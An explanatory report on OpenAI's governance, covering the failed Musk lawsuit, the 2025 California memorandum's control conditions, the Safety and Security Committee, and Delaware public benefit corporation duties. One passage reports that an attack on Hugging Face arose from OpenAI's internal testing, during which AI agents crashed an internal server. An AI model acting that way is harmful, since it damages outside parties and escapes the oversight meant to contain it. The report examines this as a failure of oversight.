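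In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued. She accepted for now that Musk could sue as the creator of a trust, but whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. His emails with OpenAI's other founders were highly suggestive but did not settle the question, and some evidence implied that he had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. Fortune reported that if there was a trust, she was inclined to stop OpenAI from leaving the nonprofit's control.

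OpenAI then asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case without a trial. It argued first that Musk had lost any interest in the money by giving most of it through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard, where the donor gives up ownership of the money, gets an immediate tax deduction, and then recommends which charities should receive it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in January 2026. Musk had recommended OpenAI and the funds had paid it, and ruling otherwise would have made a large share of American charitable gifts much harder to enforce.

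Second, OpenAI argued that Musk had given money for its general purposes, which would not create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence on Musk's two conditions conflicted enough to need a trial. She added that a condition can be specific even if it matches what the charity already does.

The fraud claim rested partly on what OpenAI's leaders had written in private. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding the organisation unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman also reassured Musk. In November Brockman wrote in his own notes that if OpenAI became a for-profit within three months, "then it was a lie". In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's big donors had paid for an open project so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing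 on its back".

#### What Musk wanted from the court

In January 2026 Musk asked for more than $100 billion of OpenAI's gains, which the nonprofit would have paid to him. His expert calculated the amount by multiplying the value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, and then by the portion the expert credited to Musk's contributions.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request, asking for the gains to go to the charity, for Altman to leave its board, and for the court to reverse the October 2025 recapitalisation and supervise OpenAI's future product releases. OpenAI (2026) called this an ambush. Its lawyers argued that Musk was again suing on the charity's behalf, which the judge had already said he could not do. They added that California law lets only a fellow director, a large enough group of the charity's members or the attorney general ask a court to remove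 a director.

Under OpenAI's argument, a donor like Musk would, oddly, have had standing to seek $100 billion from the charity for himself but not to have money returned to it. *L.B. Research* weighs against that argument, because the donor there wanted the money to stay in medical education. The trial ended before any court had to choose a remedy.

#### The verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict covered his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day, said that substantial evidence supported it and dismissed both claims.

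OpenAI defeated Musk's suit, but no court has found that it kept its commitments to its donors. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether Musk had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether Microsoft had helped. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also didn't reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

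IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported that the time limits for suing were three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he understood what was happening only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

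He had some basis for saying he didn't know everything. There was no evidence that Altman had told him about the size of the profit caps, or about the nonprofit's transfer of all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property to the new company. The jury evidently thought he knew enough, or should have found out.

Musk said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when a person should have discovered a wrong. A party can also normally appeal only when the whole case is over, and the competition claims were still pending, so on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the first phase. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account written after 10 August, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not yet filed an appeal. She had meanwhile appointed a mediator to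 try to settle the entire dispute. xAI did file an appeal last summer, but in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

#### Time limits and gradual change

Time limits are a particular problem when a charity changes gradually, because donors may not have a strong case until it is too late to sue. A donor who sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit still controlled the business, that investors' profits were capped and that the mission came first. All of that was true, and the suit might well have failed. The jury thought that by 2024, when the nonprofit proposed to give up control, it was too late to sue over the earlier changes.

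Courts could treat each large step as a new breach with its own deadline for suing. Musk might then have brought a timely claim against the recapitalisation, but he didn't amend his complaint when the recapitalisation closed, and his own expert on nonprofits testified that his concern was with the earlier restructurings. California's attorney general is in a better position because the office has ten years to act. In principle it could still have sued in 2026 over what OpenAI did in 2019, but it had little reason to because it had just negotiated a settlement.

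### Whether a court could tell if "all of humanity" had been betrayed

A purpose as broad as benefiting all of humanity is legally valid. The *Restatement* accepts trusts for the poor, for education and for research, and says that no fixed standard determines which purposes benefit the community. But a judge deciding whether a charity has fulfilled such a purpose needs something to compare its conduct with. In *L.B. Research*, for example, the judges could check whether there was a qualified professor of surgery.

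Musk avoided this difficulty by suing over whether OpenAI is a nonprofit and whether it publishes its technology, instead of over humanity's welfare. A court can establish whether OpenAI meets these two conditions, but they are imperfect measures of its mission, and enforcing them can defeat it. For example, publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would keep the promise of open source but might be a disaster for humanity.

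Under its founding documents, OpenAI may not be organised for private gain, which provides another fairly definite test. Judges have long experience of deciding whether insiders enriched themselves or whether a charity sold an asset for much less than it was worth.

They have no such experience of deciding whether a new model should come out in March or June. An early release might help students and patients, put some people out of work and slightly raise the risk of an accident that could affect anyone. All of these people are part of humanity. A director could honestly defend either date, and could add that revenue from an early release would pay for the charity's other work. When OpenAI's lawyers opposed Musk's request for court supervision, they argued that a judge would have to review one business decision after another with no "workable limiting principle". They had an obvious interest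 in saying so, but it is hard to see what principle the judge would have used.

A court could still recognise an extreme case. Suppose the minutes of a board meeting recorded that the company's engineers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, that nobody disputed the figure, and that the directors approved the release to meet a revenue target. A judge wouldn't need a theory of what benefits humanity to conclude that the directors had ignored humanity's benefit, because the evidence would concern their reasons, which courts routinely examine in fiduciary duty cases.

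Directors who expect such a case have an incentive to keep vague minutes. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require the Safety and Security Committee to document each important decision at the time, with evidence that it considered only the mission. The attorneys general can also negotiate specific duties in advance, so that a case doesn't depend on what benefits humanity. For example, a judge could easily determine whether OpenAI went ahead with a release after the committee told it to stop, even if the judge couldn't determine whether the release had served humanity.

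## What control by a nonprofit means: the conditions set for OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California contains several duties specific enough for a judge to check. In the agreement, dated 27 October 2025, the nonprofit accepted conditions and the state agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation. The 28 clauses, published in full by the California Attorney General (2025), are meant to keep the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of OpenAI Group.

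### Three meanings of control

Control of a company can mean the legal power to choose its directors. It can also mean being able to use that power in practice, which requires good information, staff who understand that information and a company that will survive the decision. Or it can mean independence, where the people with the power don't work for the company, sit on its board or profit from its growth.

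In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit had outside directors with no equity and the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it lacked the practical ability to make the dismissal last. A nonprofit could have the opposite problem if it employed 100 inspectors and could read every company document, but its directors all ran the company as well. It would know exactly what the company was doing, but its directors would have little reason to object.

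### The power to choose directors

The OpenAI Foundation's legal power comes from its Class N shares, a special class of stock in OpenAI Group. Under clause 2, only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors while the Foundation holds these shares. The Foundation's board can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

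The Foundation's 26% stake makes such a vote hard to win. If every share carries one vote, removing a director the Foundation supported would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, the figure would fall to 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so shareholders who removed a director for being cautious couldn't install a reckless one.

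Clause 7 stops OpenAI Group from bypassing the Foundation in other ways. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, issue more Class N shares, or alter its certificate or bylaws in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create other shares that can vote on directors. Without that last rule, the company could create a class of shares with enough votes to outvote the Foundation.

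The nonprofit has less direct power over the chief executive than it had in 2023, when a simple majority of its board could dismiss him. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, analysed the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025 and said that dismissal now takes two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). To remove Altman, the Foundation would have to persuade enough of those directors or replace them first.

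### Safety decisions and the committee that reviews them

Clause 3 gives OpenAI Group the same mission as the Foundation. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against shareholders' interests, but under clause 8 OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues". In the invented example, a company released a model early because three more months of testing would have cost it $6 billion. Under this rule, its directors could not have considered that loss to shareholders.

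The rule's scope therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets the phrase. A decision about whether to release a model that failed a safety test clearly qualifies, but a decision about how to divide computing power between safety research and paying customers might not. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

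Under Clause 8, directors can also still argue that the mission needs money, an argument OpenAI's lawyers had made to California in May 2025. A director who believed this could favour a profitable release without giving any weight to shareholders.

The Safety and Security Committee is the Foundation's main means of applying the rule. Peters reported for The Verge that in September 2024 OpenAI gave the committee the authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was then its chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2025) noted that Kolter's job became much more significant once the two states made his oversight a key part of their agreements.

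Under clause 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Clause 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The company writes those thresholds, so if the committee could act only when a model exceeded them, the company could limit the committee's power by raising them.

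Under clause 10, the committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but may attend all its meetings and receive the information its directors get. The other members may sit on both boards. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, although it must give the contract to California's attorney general.

The committee's ability to do its work depends largely on clause 13. The clause requires the company to give the Foundation the staff, research, models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, but only if the Foundation asks for them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

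The clauses on independence are weaker. Clause 14 requires that, within a year, one more director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. Clause 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent but lets OpenAI Group's board judge whether a member's outside interests are a problem. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training about their separate duties from OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

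### What the attorneys general can do

Clause 18 requires members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to California's attorney general twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff every quarter. Clause 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

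If the two sides disagree about the memorandum, clause 24 sends the dispute to San Francisco Superior Court. It sets no fines, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for a suitable order. The agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone, but a later attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it.

The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group is not a party, even though many of the promises concern its conduct. The arrangement works as long as the Foundation controls OpenAI Group and can make it comply.

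Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set her conditions in a separate document, a Statement of No Objection, which adds little of substance to California's agreement. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two agreements and matched Delaware's conditions with Californian ones, while only California had terms about keeping the headquarters and charitable assets in the state. Delaware's agreement does, however, add a second official who can act if California's does not. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026).

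California and Delaware worded their conditions differently, which could have mattered. California's clause 14 refers to a "current" director serving only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave OpenAI Group's board. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its condition as requiring at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the company's board, so a new director would clearly count.

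### If the committee wants to stop a profitable release

Suppose OpenAI Group expects a new model to earn $3 billion in its first three months. The internal group that assesses risks under the company's Preparedness Framework finds the model is below every threshold. The framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or his delegate, and Altman approves the release. Kolter's committee, which company leaders brief before major releases, thinks the tests missed a serious danger.

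On paper, the committee can halt the release under clause 11 even though the thresholds allow it, and its members are not allowed to consider the $3 billion. Altman cannot overrule them because of the approval right in clause 9. He could still argue that the dispute is about the product's quality, which would put it outside the committee's authority, or that a delay would harm the mission by keeping a useful medical tool from patients. The committee would have to take the second argument seriously, because the mission is to benefit humanity, which includes those patients.

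OpenAI Group's shareholders could not remove Kolter, because he isn't on that company's board. The Foundation's full board is a greater threat to him, since it presumably can replace the committee's members or reduce the committee's powers. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, where they would have heard about the lost $3 billion. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but no clause requires notice before it replaces the members, as long as the new chair, like Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board.

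The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the attorney general or the public if the committee stops a release, or if it considers stopping one and then backs down. California's officials might learn of either at a quarterly meeting if they knew to ask about it.

If the committee's members tried to protect revenue by allowing a release they should have stopped, they would breach their duty to the mission and the attorney general could sue. But the attorney general would need a record of the members' reasons to tell that release from any other, and the memorandum doesn't require them to keep one.

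### If investors ask for the Class N shares

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Suppose that before the listing a group of investors offers to put in an extra $50 billion if the Foundation gives up its Class N shares.

Under clause 2, the Foundation's board makes the decision, and OpenAI Group's shareholders cannot vote to take the shares away. The Foundation's directors must act for the mission, so they would have to believe that the extra capital would do more for humanity than keeping the power to choose the company's board. Directors could persuade themselves of this. In December 2024, the nonprofit's board proposed giving up control in exchange for ordinary shares.

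California should have at least 21 days' notice of any surrender of the Class N shares. Clause 19 does not list a surrender by name, but it covers a change of control and any change to the company's certificate that ends the Foundation's right to appoint directors, and a surrender would almost certainly involve one or the other. Under clause 20, the notice must include all material facts, and the 21 days do not start until it does. The attorney general can hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware must also receive notice, but the memorandum gives nobody else a right to advance notice.

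The attorney general cannot veto the surrender. To stop it, the office would have to persuade the Foundation to change its mind or ask a court to intervene, with only three weeks to prepare. Jennings spent more than a year reviewing the recapitalisation, and Bonta's investigation lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office. A credible threat to sue might delay the surrender, since investors would not want to pay $50 billion for rights that a judge could take back.

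The surrender would also remove much of the remaining protection, because the approval rights in clause 7 last only while the Foundation holds the shares. Without those rights, the Foundation could no longer stop OpenAI Group from removing the mission-only rule from its certificate. California could accuse the Foundation of breaking the memorandum, but the Foundation would no longer have the power to make OpenAI Group comply.

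### Why critics doubt the nonprofit's independence

The most common objection is that almost the same people sit on both boards. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, OpenAI said in 2025 that every member of the nonprofit's board would also serve on the company's board, some as observers. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the outlet that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence to work well.

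Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, while a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders might learn about problems late. But Kolter can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings without being one of its directors, so the Foundation could get the same information with much less overlap.

Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint directors won't protect the mission. It will still protect the directors, because large investors such as Microsoft can't choose their own candidates. The campaign cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering new voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

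Staffing is a separate problem, because part-time directors can hardly review the safety work of a company with thousands of employees alone. Lopatto and Field, who covered Musk's trial for The Verge, reported that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Those employees work for the company that the committee is supposed to check, and a committee without its own experts depends on them to tell it what to worry about.

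Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His objection was fair when he made it in October 2025, although the attempt to dismiss Altman complicated it, and testimony the following spring weakened it further.

### How the terms compare with OpenAI's first proposal

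The best defence of the conditions is that OpenAI originally proposed much less, as even Not For Private Gain acknowledged. Its comparison also includes the earlier capped-profit structure:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Yes on safety and security issues, otherwise no |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
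| What can attorneys general oversee? | The business, through the nonprofit that ran it | The separate charity only | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |

In every row, the nonprofit gained a say compared with the proposal but lost something compared with the structure OpenAI already had. Which comparison is fairer depends on what would have happened if the attorneys general had refused. The agreement was a retreat if they could have kept the 2019 structure intact, but a good settlement if a long court battle would have ended with a judge accepting something close to the first proposal.

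The attorneys general may also supervise OpenAI more closely than before, even though their authority covers less of the business. Not For Private Gain argued that they previously had a broad power that they could choose to use. They now have scheduled meetings and a list of specific promises, and it is easier to prove that someone broke a promise than that a director breached a duty to humanity.

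The agreement also keeps the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Clause 4 requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to pursue its mission. An official in Delaware's office called this one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company legally. OpenAI has also not said how it would decide that another project was close enough.

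### The first year

By early September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain had checked 20 of the conditions against public information. It confirmed that OpenAI was meeting five, including those on the headquarters, the Class N shares and the published Charter. It marked eight more as "presumed compliant", meaning it had seen no sign of a breach. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the directors took their training or what they told the attorneys general. The campaign considered three conditions potentially breached, one partly met and one uncertain. The deadlines for the other two had not yet passed.

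#### The second independent director

OpenAI met one of those deadlines on 9 September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's. Two months earlier, it had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Christiano and Kolter are now the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, four short of the six needed for a majority.

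*OpenAI Report Card* gives OpenAI little credit for the appointment, calling it the bare minimum "at the last minute". The appointment only met the minimum number required, but OpenAI made it seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano's expertise also fits the job. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director who knew about safety, because the Foundation's main remaining power over the business concerns safety decisions.

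EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition representing more than 60 California nonprofits, probably wrote the card. The card mentions a letter its writers sent to Bonta in May 2026, and the Economic Security Project announced a letter to him from the coalition. For over a year before the agreement, EyesOnOpenAI had argued that the state should make OpenAI hand its charitable assets to an independent organisation, as Blue Cross of California had done. It therefore has a reason to grade the agreement harshly.

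*OpenAI Report Card* can still be right on the facts, and readers can check many of them against the memorandum. But it incorrectly states that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and resource the Safety and Security Committee properly. Clause 13 requires the company to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs and doesn't mention the committee's staffing. If the Foundation doesn't ask for help, it may be neglecting its duty to the mission, but it isn't breaking that clause.

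#### Staff and public reporting

The Foundation seems to have asked for little, or at least has published nothing to suggest otherwise. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had an employee dedicated to overseeing the company, and it still had no chief executive in September 2026. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the recapitalisation, and the people it has announced since then mostly run its grant programmes.

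Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. His description is still odd, because the nonprofit's most important remaining power is to overrule the company on safety. The Foundation planned to give away at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, about 0.5% of its stake, which was then worth close to $200 billion.

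Clause 17 requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The company had not published one by early September 2026, and Not For Private Gain expected the first around late October. It isn't clear whether OpenAI met that date. The clause doesn't specify what the report must contain, so promotional material about ChatGPT's uses in schools might satisfy it. The campaign asked for details that would let outsiders judge the nonprofit's control, such as the committee's budget and each time it delayed a model.

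#### How the committee has used its powers

The best evidence that the committee does anything comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He told the court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony contradicts the idea that the committee approves whatever the company sends it. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The committee has had the power to delay launches since September 2024, so both requests may have come before the memorandum. The company may not have resisted because it respects the committee's judgement, or because the committee has never asked for anything that would hurt the company.

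OpenAI has held back models for other reasons. In August 2026 it slowed work on its Astra model because its Preparedness Framework required stronger safeguards first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was following its own procedure, so the decision does not show what the committee would have done if the company had continued without those safeguards.

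The framework does not yet reflect the agreement. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so in September 2026 it still did not mention that the company and the nonprofit were now separate, or that the committee could stop a release that the thresholds allowed. An employee who relied on it would learn that the chief executive could decide, but not that the committee could overrule him. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the document.

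The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder case, because it began during internal testing, before there was a release to halt. The committee's authority covers safety practices in "model development" as well as deployment, so it could have demanded better containment if it had known of the problem. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July, the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

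Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. If the committee did hear about them, it either failed to act or acted too weakly. Otherwise, its power to intervene was useless because the company controlled what it heard. Kolter's right to information might not have helped, since clause 10 entitles him to what OpenAI Group's board receives, and the board may not have known either. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

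California does not appear to have got all the information it wanted from the attorney general's meetings with OpenAI either. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack in November 2026, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and heavily limited records. The state named the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group, but sued under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

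## What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors, but they owe their duties to the company. Delaware's statute for public benefit corporations defines those duties and also applies to Anthropic's directors. It requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and the company's named public benefit.

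The Delaware Code doesn't rank these interests or set a minimum weight for any of them. It also defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on almost anyone other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, religious, medical or technological. A student lender and a frontier AI developer can both be PBCs, and the same brief provisions govern both boards.

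A balancing decision passes the statute's test if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't count as a conflict unless it would be one in an ordinary company. A director with $100 million of stock could therefore vote to release a model early and still count as disinterested. OpenAI's 2019 partnership agreement would have barred a director with a financial stake from such a vote.

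### The first court decision on the duty

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no court ruled directly on its directors' duties until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The ruling came from the Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about Delaware companies.

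The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 MPower urgently needed cash to meet the terms of its debt. Two investment funds, which already held a quarter of its shares and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million if they could also convert that debt into shares. The deal would give them nearly 85% of the company at $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 a share that MPower had charged in 2021. Three directors with no ties to the funds looked for a better offer, then approved the deal. Holders of more than half the shares had objected and asked for a vote, but it never took place.

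Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the three directors, mainly for not searching hard enough for other investors. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule from a 1986 case about the cosmetics company Revlon. The judge, Nathan Cook, decided in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) that PBC directors have no such duty, because a duty to consider only price would contradict the duty to balance. He did not decide whether courts should still examine such a sale more closely than an everyday business decision.

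Cook dismissed the case because the shareholders had given no reason to think the directors failed the statute's test. He read the sound judgement requirement as a ban on waste, which in Delaware law means a company gives something away and gets nothing in return. An AI company that released a model early would get revenue, and one that delayed would get a lower risk of an accident, so neither decision would come close to waste.

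A claimant would therefore have to show that the directors had a conflict or were uninformed. The MPower shareholders accepted that there was no conflict. They argued only after filing their complaint that the directors had not balanced anything, and they offered no evidence. Cook pointed out that they could have asked for the company's records before suing. Someone challenging an unsafe release could request the records first and use them to show, for example, that the directors had approved it without asking for the test results.

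The law firm Akerman called the provision "a potent basis for obtaining dismissal" when an independent and informed committee has made the decision. That is probably right, although this case was easy because the shareholders conceded so much. A better-prepared claim might at least get a court to examine how the directors weighed the three interests.

Even directors who failed to balance the interests would be unlikely to owe damages. Most companies' certificates protect directors from damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a failure to balance is not disloyalty or bad faith if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the certificate says otherwise. A claimant could still ask a court to block the decision. Investors who had pressed for the decision would also have a defence. Cook dismissed the claim that the two funds had helped the directors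 breach their duties, because the directors had not breached them.

Obsolete reported in 2025 that no court had ever held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars could not find any case about enforcing one. The MPower decision didn't change that, because the shareholders wanted a better financial deal and weren't trying to enforce the company's public benefit.

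### Which shareholders can sue

Several shareholders of a private PBC may combine their holdings to reach the 2% needed to sue over the balancing duty. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than that, but it can replace the directors without going to court.

Shareholders in a listed company can sue if together they own 2% of its stock or $2 million of it, whichever is less. In any listed company worth more than $100 million, the threshold is therefore $2 million. OpenAI was planning a possible listing at the time of Musk's trial, according to *Musk Didn't Read 'Fine Print' on OpenAI For-Profit Pivot*. If OpenAI lists, its threshold will fall from billions of dollars to $2 million, and a thousand people with $2,000 of stock each could sue together. Anthropic's shareholders can already do this, because the company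 listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

The threshold for suing is the same for shareholders who think the directors gave too little weight to profit as for those who think they neglected safety, but the first group may have more reason to sue. In the invented example, a three-month delay cost the company $6 billion and reduced its own expected loss from an accident by $1 billion, so an investor with 2% of the shares would be $100 million worse off. If the directors released the model without the delay, the strangers it would have protected could not sue.

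Investors who own shares across the whole market might sue to make directors more cautious, and a stock market listing makes it much easier for them to qualify to sue. But the lenient test for directors' decisions would probably defeat their claim, as it would a claim by investors who wanted a faster release. The test therefore makes it hard for shareholders to enforce safety in court, but it also protects directors who decide to delay a release.

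### What the form allows and what it requires

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting the shareholders. That makes it hard to justify spending $6 billion to delay a model's release when the delay saves the company $1 billion. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can defend the same delay by pointing to the harm to others that it would prevent. They can also defend releasing the model, as long as they have informed themselves about that harm.

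Some company certificates go further and make safety, or a mission that includes it, the only thing directors may consider in certain decisions. OpenAI Group has a clause of this kind for safety and security issues. The choice in the invented example depends on which rule applies:

| Decision | Ordinary company | PBC | PBC with a safety-only clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay the release at a cost of $6 billion | Allowed only if directors think shareholders will benefit in the long run | Allowed | Allowed, and required if they think it is safer |
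| Release the model now to avoid losing the $6 billion | Allowed | Allowed if directors have weighed the harm to others | Forbidden |
| Sell the company to a lower bidder with a better safety record | Forbidden once directors have decided to sell control | Allowed | Depends on whether the sale counts as a safety decision |

The freedom to accept a lower bid matters because takeovers can push a company away from its social commitments. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, considered this freedom one of the most important consequences of the PBC form. Directors of a PBC can consider which buyer would treat employees, customers and society best. Frederick Alexander and his co-authors, whom Cook cites along with Strine, thought courts might still require directors to make reasonable efforts to increase the total value of a deal before deciding how to share it. Cook's ruling does not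 rule this out.

The MPower decision supports Hart and Zingales's doubt that judges would do much to enforce a benefit corporation's mission. But the decision also makes it much harder for a PBC's directors to claim that the law obliges them to maximise the share price, so Strine can be right about boards that want to resist commercial pressure even if Hart and Zingales are right about those that don't. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that directors "can and must" balance the three interests, but so far their permission to do so is much better established than their obligation.

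A safety-only clause gives a court a more definite rule to enforce. If the minutes showed that directors had released a model to meet a revenue target, those directors would have violated the clause by considering revenue, which directors of an ordinary PBC may legitimately do.

Such a clause may also be easier to enforce for procedural reasons. The statute's lenient test and its 2% threshold both concern the duty to balance, so a shareholder could argue that neither applies where the certificate forbids balancing. The company could reply that the clause only changes how its directors balance and that the statute still protects them. No court has decided the question.

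It is hard to decide how much such a clause should cover. If directors could consider only safety, they would struggle to justify releasing any model, since keeping it on a secure computer is nearly always safer. A workable clause therefore has to apply only to some decisions or refer to a broader mission that includes a model's benefits. Limiting it to some decisions leads to disputes about which ones count, and a broader mission lets directors argue that an early release would help more people than it endangered.

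### A report every two years

At least once every two years, a Delaware PBC must send its shareholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards and an assessment of the results.

The board chooses the objectives and the standards. An AI company could set an objective of publishing ten safety papers a year, meet it and truthfully report success, even if it had cut safety testing from eight weeks to three. Shareholders would learn about the shorter testing period only if the board had chosen to measure it.

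Delaware requires less of public benefit corporations than many other states do. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) explains that those states require outside evaluations, a director or officer responsible for the benefit, or a yearly report that anyone can read. In Delaware these are optional, and only shareholders have a right to the company's statement on its public benefit. If the company is listed, however, anyone can gain that right by buying a share. OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter than Delaware law because it requires a yearly public report.

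### How a company gives up the form

A PBC can become an ordinary company by amending its certificate. Open Casebook explains that the board must propose the change, so shareholders can't force it on unwilling directors. The Delaware Code then requires approval by a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote, and by a majority of any class of shares that has a separate vote. Shares that aren't voted count against the change. If the holders of 70% of the shares voted, just over 71% of their votes would have to be in favour.

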